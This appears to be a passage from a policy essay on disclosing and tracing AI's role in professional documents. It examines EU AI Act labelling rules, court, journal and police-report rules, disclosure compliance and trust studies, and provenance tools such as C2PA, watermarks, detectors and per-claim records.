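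The officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Green criticises this kind of reassurance because it assumes that the reviewing doctors catch the errors. But the officials also described safeguards that don't depend on that assumption alone. Reviewers score the risk of each disagreement between the doctor and the AI, the company reports monthly, and the state can cancel the pilot. These safeguards are close to the institutional oversight Green wants, except that the public did not get to approve the plan first.

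Sampling also changes who is responsible. Once the AI issues prescriptions by itself, no doctor has to take the blame for a decision they never saw, which avoids Elish's crumple zone. But the patient then has no individual doctor to hold responsible, so the company and the state need to decide in advance who will compensate anyone the AI harms.

The Utah approach is workable because it has a long run of similar decisions, a short list of permitted answers, and someone who sees all the results and can stop the system. Most reports and filings lack these conditions. A consultancy writes each report once, so a partner can't learn its error rate by sampling reports on other subjects. The firm could still sample tasks that recur across reports, such as formatting references or copying figures from contracts. It would check all of them at first and move to samples only if the error rate proved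 low. A partner would still review the estimates and recommendations in every report.

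## Do disclosure rules keep the AI's part visible?

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations and professionals to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They don't have to disclose this if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

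Suppose a health agency uses a model to draft a web page about a vaccine. The agency must label the page if it posts the draft without review, but it can publish the same words without a label if one of its doctors reviews the page and the agency takes responsibility for it.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the disclosure duties aim to reduce deception, misinformation and fraud and to help people make informed decisions. The exemption fits those aims if a competent reviewer removes the errors and readers know whom to hold responsible for any that remain. It also spares newspapers from labelling every article with a paragraph that a model drafted and an editor checked. But reviewers differ greatly in how many errors they catch, and the exemption lets publishers omit the text's origin without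 requiring them to describe the review.

### What counts as review

The Commission's guidelines define review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least a fact-check. A spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval is not enough, so a signer who did not read the text, like GMAC's mortgage officer, would not qualify. The exemption no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after sign-off. The publisher must also publish who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

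The requirements for proving review are much weaker than the definition of review. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the disclosure rules. Media companies that already have editorial rules can rely on those. Other signatories must have a policy that names the person responsible and describes their review procedures and staff, but they don't have to document the review of any particular text.

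*Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), an Italian legal site's copy of the code's first draft, includes requirements to record the date of each review and a reference to the approved version, such as a file name. The final code omits both requirements, which would have taken little effort to meet and would have let an investigator check whether the published text was the one the reviewer had approved. Under the final code, an authority that doubts a particular article can ask for the publisher's policy but may find no record that anyone followed it.

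Article 50(4) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and texts generated before then need no label. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Under a separate duty, AI companies have had to add machine-readable marks to the output of older systems since 2 December. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the Commission.

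Much professional work is outside the rule because it isn't published. The guidelines' example is a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations. The rule does cover reports for investors on a listed company's website, though the company can avoid the label by having qualified staff review them. The rule would probably also have covered EY's loyalty report if EY had published it in Europe this autumn, because it informed the public about consumer fraud. EY could still have left it unlabelled if its partners had checked the facts.

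### Courts, journals and police forces

Some American judges have required lawyers to declare their use of AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing, or that a person had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar rule for its own cases but dropped it in 2024. Starr's certificate is more useful than a bare declaration because lawyers who used AI also had to certify that the text had been checked. Florida's newer rule has the further advantage that these lawyers don't have to single themselves out, since it requires verification that legal authorities exist whether or not a lawyer used AI.

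Academic journals usually ask authors to disclose AI use in the paper. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals. At the start of 2025, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI use, 2 allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. A few journals collect the disclosure in a cover letter or submission form, which the paper's readers will not see.

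The strictest of these rules is California's, which covers police reports. *SB 524* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes software that drafts reports from an officer's body-camera audio for the officer to review. Such reports can influence decisions about charges, bail and guilt. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield, head of the state's association of public defenders, warns that police narratives often "become the default truth".

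California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires any police report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose that fact and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". The police agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. The governor signed the bill on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it is now in force.

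Unlike in the EU, the officer's review does not remove the duty to disclose. Others can also use the draft to check the officer's work. If both the draft and the signed report describe a suspect as "reaching for" an object, a defence lawyer can ask the officer whether they saw the suspect do this or accepted the software's wording. EFF, an American digital rights group, supported the bill partly because keeping the draft would help lawyers and judges see which parts the AI had written.

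Without such a rule, the draft may not be saved. EFF had earlier reported that Draft One, a program made by the police equipment company Axon, did not keep its original drafts. EFF calls it the most popular product of its kind. After the law passed, EFF wrote that it was still unclear whether such products broke existing laws on keeping public records.

The California law has gaps too. It covers software that works from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not apply to an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot. It requires agencies to keep the draft but does not itself give defendants a right to see it.

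| Rule | Does human review remove the duty to disclose? | Evidence of review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Yes, if someone also takes editorial responsibility | A general description of the review process |
| Judge Starr's order | No | The lawyer's certificate |
| Typical journal policy | No | Usually none beyond the author's statement |
| California's police-report law | No | The officer's signature and the AI's first draft |

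### Do people comply?

Few authors seem to disclose AI use in their papers. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI writing help in the methods or acknowledgements, about one in a thousand. The share rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated AI content at roughly 17 percent, about 40 times the 2025 disclosure rate.

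The ratio of 40 to 1 is rough because it compares an estimated share of AI content, based on word patterns, with a share of papers, and because the search would have missed disclosures elsewhere in a paper or in a cover letter. Not every author who disclosed nothing broke a rule, since some policies exempt light editing. A critic quoted by Bradford in the magazine The Scientist wants publishers to drop that exemption because nobody knows where light editing ends. But even if the true ratio were 10 to 1, readers would not see most of the AI's part.

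A missing disclosure is almost no evidence that the author worked without AI. If 17.2 percent of papers used AI and 0.43 percent disclosed it, then 16.8 percent of the papers with no disclosure used it.

He and Bu's other main finding, from the abstracts of 5.2 million papers, is that AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with AI policies as in journals without them. This is weaker evidence against disclosure rules than the paper's title suggests, because most of these policies allow AI and only ask authors to mention it, so a disclosure rule could work perfectly without reducing AI use.

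A better test is whether the rules produce disclosures. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70 percent of the journals overall had one, so the policies may have made little difference. He and Bu did not know when each policy began, so some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers they studied.

Researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of disclosure forms, often described disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody verifies the statements. Many reviewers at ICML 2026 admitted breaking the conference's rules on AI, which gives little reason to expect people to comply where checking is difficult.

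### The penalty for honesty

Authors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because disclosure can make people trust them less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people who disclosed AI use. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20 percent less. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a person had reviewed the AI's output. It also fell when disclosure was compulsory, according to *The transparency dilemma*, which reports the experiments.

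Professionals also judge one another less favorably for using AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians read about a doctor and rated their clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 when the doctor used no AI, 4.99 when the doctor used it to verify a decision and 3.79 when it was the main tool for deciding. The public's reaction was milder in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 American adults. Average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to between 3.15 and 3.32 when participants learned the doctor used AI.

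Honesty is still better than exposure. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use. If disclosure costs an author *d* in lost trust, exposure costs *x*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, silence is cheaper whenever

$$q\,x < d$$

If being caught using AI loses an author twice as much trust as disclosing it, for example, an author who cares only about trust will stay silent unless the chance of being caught is above 50 percent. For most documents, that chance is probably far lower. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, warn that the penalty for disclosure can encourage people to hide their AI use and punish those who follow the rules, even when their work is just as good.

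Readers may be right to trust a report less when they learn that a model drafted it, because it could include invented references, particularly if nobody describes what was checked. But this is unfair to authors who disclose, since an author who hides the same use keeps the reader's full trust.

Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested disclosures with different levels of detail on 40 news readers and concluded that not every disclosure lowers trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about the abstracts' origin when there was no disclosure. Disclosure settled those suspicions and increased trust. If readers come to assume that most professionals use AI, they may stop taking silence as a sign of human work, and the trust penalty for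 disclosure could shrink.

A rule could also require authors to disclose AI use but keep the disclosure from reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers rated papers that were identical except for the statement about AI use. They showed no sign of penalizing papers when the statement said that AI had only assisted. Some gave lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all did when it said that AI had done all the work. The paper suggests that conferences using AI reviewers require the statement but consider hiding it from those reviewers. Conferences could still publish the statement with accepted papers so that readers see it. But reviewers who don't know that an agent ran the experiments lack one reason to examine the code and data more closely.

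### What "AI was used" leaves out

A general statement that an author used AI doesn't show which claims anyone checked. The same statement could accompany a report in which a model only corrected the punctuation or one in which it invented the central estimate. Readers who respond by trusting the whole document a little less will doubt the verified claims more than they should, while still placing too much trust in the rest.

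A disclosure can also mislead. The one in Deloitte's corrected Australian report left out the chatbots that produced the false references. Vague statements also protect authors from readers' reactions. In the DAISY study, two researchers were worried about those reactions, so one planned to "keep it high level" and the other would mention AI only if its use was substantial.

A detailed account of how a text was written may not tell readers whether anyone checked its facts. In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, Cable lists ten steps by which a handwritten draft became a blog post. ChatGPT transcribed the notes, suggested edits and criticised the argument, and Cable decided which changes to accept. A reader learns far more from this than from "AI was used", and can reasonably conclude that the ideas are Cable's own. But the list includes no separate check of the finished article's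 factual claims. For a consultant's report, a shorter statement could be more useful: "A model formatted the references. An analyst opened all 40 sources. Nobody has independently checked the market estimate."

### Haber's five stages

Haber doubts that general warnings help much, because people ignore them, and proposes stopping AI errors at five stages instead. The table applies those stages to two errors in Deloitte's Australian report: the invented law book and the misreported article.

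| Stage | Haber's proposals include | Invented book | Misreported article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Models that retrieve real sources and check their own output | Probably stopped | Possibly stopped |
| Containment | Specific warnings, and a required check before anyone uses the output | Stopped if staff searched for the title | Stopped if staff read the article |
| Control | Checks by courts, regulators and other institutions before they accept the work | Stopped if the department searched for the title | Stopped if an expert read the article |
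| Mitigation | Tracking known errors in the databases professionals use | Too late, but could limit the spread | Too late, but could limit the spread |
| Resilience | New guidance every two years, and regular training | Might prevent a later case | Might prevent a later case |

Preventing invented references is more attractive than catching them later because it doesn't depend on a tired reviewer noticing them. Deloitte used a chatbot to format references, a task that ordinary software can do by copying the details from a library database.

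Containment is less certain. Haber wants software to require professionals to confirm that they have verified high-risk output before exporting it. Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the chatbots' work, so they might well have clicked "confirm". Haber cites a study published by the consultancy Accenture in which highlighting possible errors helped people find more of them. They still found only 54 percent of omissions, and looking for inaccuracies made the task take up to 61 percent longer.

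Having the recipient check the citations would have been the surest way to stop the invented book, because the Australian department received the report before publishing it and could have searched for the title. It would also have been the best protection in the JMOR case in Florida, where a lawyer said the court had received the wrong draft. Haber suggests that courts make lawyers certify whether they used AI. If the lawyer's account is true, he could have signed such a certificate honestly and the false authorities would still have reached the court. Haber also suggests training court clerks to spot invented citations, which would have been more useful because the clerks would examine the version the court received.

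Haber accepts that checking all professional work by hand would be impractical and wants human checks concentrated where errors would do the most damage. Haber also criticises the EU's AI Act for generally overlooking individual professionals who use consumer chatbots. But Article 50(4) covers a freelancer who publishes a chatbot's text for work, and a firm is responsible for its employees' use. The article's larger gaps are that it leaves out unpublished work and exempts reviewed text. Haber's proposal that professionals document how they verified AI-assisted work would help fill both gaps.

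## What record could carry an output's origin to the last reader?

A disclosure statement stays in one document while people copy that document's claims into others. Suppose an analyst at an engineering firm asks a model how much it would cost to replace the boilers in a country's 1,200 schools. The model suggests $700,000 per school, or $840 million in all. The analyst puts the figure in a memo, a consultant uses the memo in a report, a ministry quotes the report in a policy paper, and a journalist repeats the figure in an article. To learn that a model made the estimate, and whether anyone checked it, the journalist's readers would need a record that stayed with the figure through all four documents.

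### Signed files

The best-known system for recording a file's history comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped found. Software that follows its standard attaches a *manifest*, a block of data about where the file came from. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest has three parts. *Assertions* are statements about the file, for example that someone created or edited it. The *claim* connects the assertions to a signer. The *digital signature* reveals any later tampering.

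Every manifest must list the actions performed on the file and include a *hard binding*, typically a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. A manifest can also list "ingredients", such as an earlier version of the file or the prompt given to a model. If the analyst's software did all this, anyone who opened the memo could confirm which program produced it and that nobody had altered it since.

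But the ministry never opens the memo. The consultant typed the figure into a new file, and the new file's manifest will list the memo only if the consultant or their software adds it as an ingredient. C2PA is voluntary, and its designers accept that a file's recorded history may have gaps.

A valid manifest doesn't show that the contents are true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. A signed memo can still contain a bad estimate, so the reader has to decide how far to trust the signer, as with a professional's signature.

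The system also suits photographs better than text. Young and colleagues note that text can carry signed metadata only in formats with room for it, such as PDF and Office files. C2PA does have a method for plain text, which stores the manifest in invisible characters. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that uses this method, the manifest can survive copying and pasting, but the standard recommends the method only where nothing else is feasible. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a note for the committee that maintains the Unicode standard for computer text, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for those characters. The hard binding also covers the whole text, so it will fail if a consultant pastes only one paragraph. For formats that can't hold a manifest, C2PA suggests keeping it in an online repository, but the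 reader then needs a way to find it from the text.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording itself, so it survives ordinary copying and pasting. Scott Aaronson, who co-authored the conjecture that PSI proved, proposed an early version, according to *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026). In a simple later scheme, software uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words each time the model picks a word, and makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green and *g* of a text's *n* words are green, the test statistic is

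$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

The score *z* measures how many standard deviations the count of green words is above the half expected by chance, though real systems count pieces of words. If 130 words out of 200 are green, *z* is 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would have so many. If the analyst puts those 200 words into an 800-word memo and writes the rest personally, about 430 words will be green and *z* falls to 2.1. About 2 percent of unmarked memos would have at least as many. In a single sentence of 20 words with 13 green ones, *z* is 1.3, and about 13 percent of unmarked sentences would have at least as many.

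Watermarks are becoming common because of the EU's new transparency rules. Anthropic has committed to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August 2026. Information Age reports that the mark will be a version of Google's SynthID, which also works by influencing word choice. It also reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the rules too.

Anthropic has warned that its watermark may be undetectable in short, mixed or heavily rewritten text, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different scheme and found that, after paraphrasing, software recognised 57 percent of one model's texts and 35 percent of another's. Better engineering can improve these detection rates, but researchers have proved that no strong watermark can withstand unlimited rewriting.

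The mark can also appear on text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. InfoQ (2026) reports that the mark doesn't encode the customer, the prompt or the conversation. That protects privacy, but someone who finds the mark learns only that Claude probably processed the text. In the boiler example, they would learn nothing about the price per school or who had checked it.

### What detectors can tell

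Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero look for the style of AI writing and need no help from the company that made the model. The best ones now rarely mistake human writing for a machine's. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested two Pangram detectors on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when hardly any could have been AI-written. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged two pages and the free, open model flagged 1,593, so a reader needs to know which version produced a score. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports that some free detectors misjudged up to 78 percent of human text.

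The table combines two tests of commercial versions from 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, used passages of about 500 words by established writers and by three leading models. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of academic papers.

| Test | Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Human writing from before 2022 | 0% | 0% |
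| | AI writing from a short prompt | 100% | 99% |
| | AI writing that imitates a given author | 90% | 89% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| | The same abstracts, reworded by a model | 64% | 38% |
| | New abstracts that a model wrote from the papers | 97% | 84% |

The two lowest rows matter most for professional work. Pangram flagged most of the reworded abstracts, although people had done the research and written the originals. A flag therefore doesn't show whether a model wrote the whole text or only improved someone's prose. A detector might well flag the boiler memo even if the analyst worked out the estimate alone and only had a model polish the text. It would probably find nothing if the model made the estimate and the analyst wrote it up in their own words.

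Detectors do worst when people try to hide AI use. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written texts through a program designed to evade detection, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 5 percent of them. Commercial detectors are also less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, and many claims are shorter than that.

In Epoch AI's independent test, GPTZero raised no false alarms on 495 human passages, which makes its scores for the EY and PwC reports somewhat more credible. But each passage had one author, whereas several people and programs may have worked on a consultant's report. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false alarms on pre-ChatGPT essays when it counted only clear "AI" verdicts, but many more for Pangram when it also counted "mixed" verdicts.

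Visokay and colleagues warn against giving detector scores "undue epistemic authority". They cite the Caine Prize for African Writing. Its organisers put the winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the paper appeared.

### A record for each claim

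People usually pass on a claim by retyping a number or summarising a paragraph. The signature stays with the original file, and watermarks and detectors only work if enough of the original wording remains. A record attached to the claim itself could stay with it through any rewording, if each writer kept a link to that record.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for recording where something came from. PROV has three basic categories. An *entity* is a thing with a history, such as a data set, a report or a single estimate. An *activity* is something that happens to entities, such as a calculation or a review. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity. Standard relations show which entities an activity used or generated, which agents took part in it, and which entities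 derive from others.

In the boiler example, the model's calculation is an activity that used a price list and generated the estimate. An engineer's check is another activity, with its own agent and result. If the consultant rounds $840 million to $850 million, the new figure is an entity derived from the old one. PROV only supplies the terms, so someone still has to write the record, store it and make sure it is accurate. C2PA allows custom assertions, so a firm could put a PROV record inside a manifest and sign it.

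The record for the estimate could be short:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | New boilers for 1,200 schools would cost $840 million |
| Made by | The model's name and version, with the date |
| Inputs | A 2023 price list and a survey of 40 schools |
| Check | The firm's engineer, named, compared the price per school with three finished projects |
| Result | Those projects cost $850,000 each on average, so the total may be nearer $1 billion |
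| Not checked | Whether the 40 schools are typical |

The engineer's comparison is an independent check because the cost of the finished projects doesn't depend on the model. It is also the most useful fact in the record, and the current chain would probably lose it at the second document:

| Document | Wording | What a reader can learn now | What a reader could learn with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
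| Analyst's memo | "$840 million (AI estimate; three recent projects cost more)" | A model made it, and a check raised doubts | The version, the inputs and the size of the discrepancy too |
| Consultant's report | "We estimate about $850 million" | The consultant's name | All of that, plus the consultant's rounding |
| Ministry paper | "Independent experts put the cost at $850 million" | The report's title, in a footnote | That the experts had relied on a model |
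| News story | "School boilers to cost $850 million, says ministry" | The ministry's name | That the only outside comparison suggested $1 billion |

The warning can disappear without anyone in this chain being dishonest. The consultant wants a number without caveats, the ministry assumes that the consultant did the work, and the journalist has room for only one sentence. Greenberg found that qualifications disappeared in much the same way from medical papers on myositis.

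The link could also disappear. If each writer keeps it with probability *k*, the chance that it survives *n* steps is $k^n$. With four steps and an 80 percent chance at each, that is about 41 percent. The 80 percent is only an illustration, because no study seems to have followed such records through a chain of real documents. A missing link in the news story would do less damage than one in the consultant's report, because a reader could still find the record through the ministry's paper. EY's web article left out the references in the firm's own report, which suggests that writers won't keep links unless an editor or client insists.

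### Software that checks references

Software could fill in one part of the record by checking whether the works cited to support a claim exist. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five such programs on the same 104 references, 33 of which had problems. One was RefChecker, the over-sensitive program that Russinovich and colleagues used. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, flagging 20 of the 71 sound references, but caught only 18 of the 33 bad ones. CheckIfExist caught 31 and wrongly flagged 34, Hallucinator caught 29 and wrongly flagged 28, and HalRef caught 24 and wrongly flagged 53.

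Many of the false alarms arose because the programs misread a reference in a PDF or because the databases had incomplete details. The test covered only three documents, so the rates are rough. At those rates, in a report with 100 references and one false one, Hallucinator would flag about 40. Someone would have to look up those 40, which is less than half the work of looking up all 100 but still means that a firm can't leave the check to software. There would also be a 12 percent chance that the program had missed the false one.

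These programs also can't detect a misreported source or check an estimate that cites no source, such as the analyst's $840 million.

### Do reviewers use what a record shows?

A label that only names a claim's origin may change little. The Greek teachers who graded students' work relied on a wrong suggestion about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague, and the doctors in Sánchez's review behaved similarly.

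In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how AI reviewers treat more specific information. The models looked for security flaws in short pieces of code, with notes from another program that had analysed the code. Some notes contained a false assurance, such as that the code checked a value before using it. Others contained a false alarm that such a check was missing. The models could have detected either error by reading the code.

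False assurances did more harm than false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they reduced the share of real flaws that some models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. A model that read a false alarm tended to look for the check that was said to be missing and find it, but one that read a false assurance often continued without looking. One model disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers and false assurances in only 28 percent. When Liu and Gao asked the same model directly to verify each statement, it refuted about three quarters of each kind, so it could usually spot false assurances but often didn't look.

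Liu and Gao printed the line of code that each note cited beside the note, but the model did no better, even though the line contradicted the false assurance. It helped more to have the model first compare each note with the code, then do the audit with a list of the notes that the code had contradicted. On new examples, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. A second model improved from 78 to 84 percent, which could be due to chance.

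An entry such as "checked, no errors found" is the kind of assurance that the models accepted too easily, though people may behave differently from models, and a cost estimate differs from code. A record would be safer if, like the boiler record, it gave the result and listed what nobody had checked, instead of marking the claim "verified". A reviewer could also test a few entries before reading the document they support.

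### How corrections travel

If the engineering firm later revises its estimate to $1 billion, it can tell the consultant. But it probably doesn't know that the ministry and the newspaper have used the original figure.

Science has better tools for this than most professions, because journals publish formal retractions and most papers have a DOI. Still, Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction and found that only 5.4 percent mentioned the retraction. Some citing authors had probably finished writing before the retraction appeared, and some may have cited a part of the paper that was still sound, but these reasons probably don't explain most of the omissions.

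Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of a 2005 trial of omega-3 fatty acids in patients with lung disease in *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*. A journal retracted the trial report in 2008 because of falsified data, but researchers were still citing it 11 years later. Of the 112 citations made after the retraction whose wording the team could examine, 107 did not mention it.

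Software has since made retractions easier to notice. In 2023 Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs, acquired Retraction Watch's database of retractions and opened it to everyone. Reference managers such as Zotero can warn researchers when a paper in their library has been retracted. These warnings depend on an identifier that connects the citation to the paper, so they don't reach someone who copies a finding without its reference.

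If the boiler estimate had an identifier, the firm could add the revised figure to the estimate's record, and software at the ministry could flag every document that linked to that record. Someone would still have to correct those documents, but a reader who followed the link from an uncorrected news story would find the new figure. Today, that reader has no link and no reason to look for a new figure. The firm should keep the old figure visible next to the new one, because the ministry may have to explain a decision it based on the old figure.

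### What the records would cost

The largest cost is probably labour. If a report contains 300 claims and each record takes five minutes, the records alone take 25 hours, without counting the checks they describe. Recording only the 20 claims that the recommendations depend on would take less than two hours. The other 280 would have no record, and a false footnote among them could still embarrass the firm, but a wrong cost estimate is usually more harmful than a wrong footnote. Software could fill in the model, version, date and input files, leaving people to describe the checks.

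Confidentiality is a harder problem. A model's inputs may include a client's accounts, a patient's history or a lawyer's privileged research. A public record could describe such inputs in general terms and include a code calculated from each file, as in C2PA's hard binding. An investigator who later obtained one of the files could confirm that the model had used it. But other readers would have to take the description on trust.

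Naming the checker can also cause problems, for instance if the subject is politically sensitive. Microsoft is exploring ways to verify a C2PA signature while protecting the signer's identity. The signature could then still serve as evidence of the signer's qualifications, but the signer would be harder to hold responsible.

Records may also make matters worse if people fill them in without checking, as GMAC's officer signed affidavits he had not read. If a firm's software won't export a report until every "check" field is filled in, a hurried employee may type "verified" in all of them. C2PA's signature would then confirm that nobody had altered the entries, even though nobody had done the checks.

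Specific entries are at least easier to test. If the engineer writes "compared with three finished projects", a reader can ask which projects, and the engineer has to be able to answer. A firm could also repeat a random sample of the recorded checks, as the surveyor could with the leases.

The consultant in the boiler example has little reason to keep a record that makes the estimate look weak, just as authors have reasons not to disclose AI use. The ministry could change this by requiring records for the main figures in the contract and refusing to accept the report without them. It would then see the $1 billion comparison before it published its own paper.
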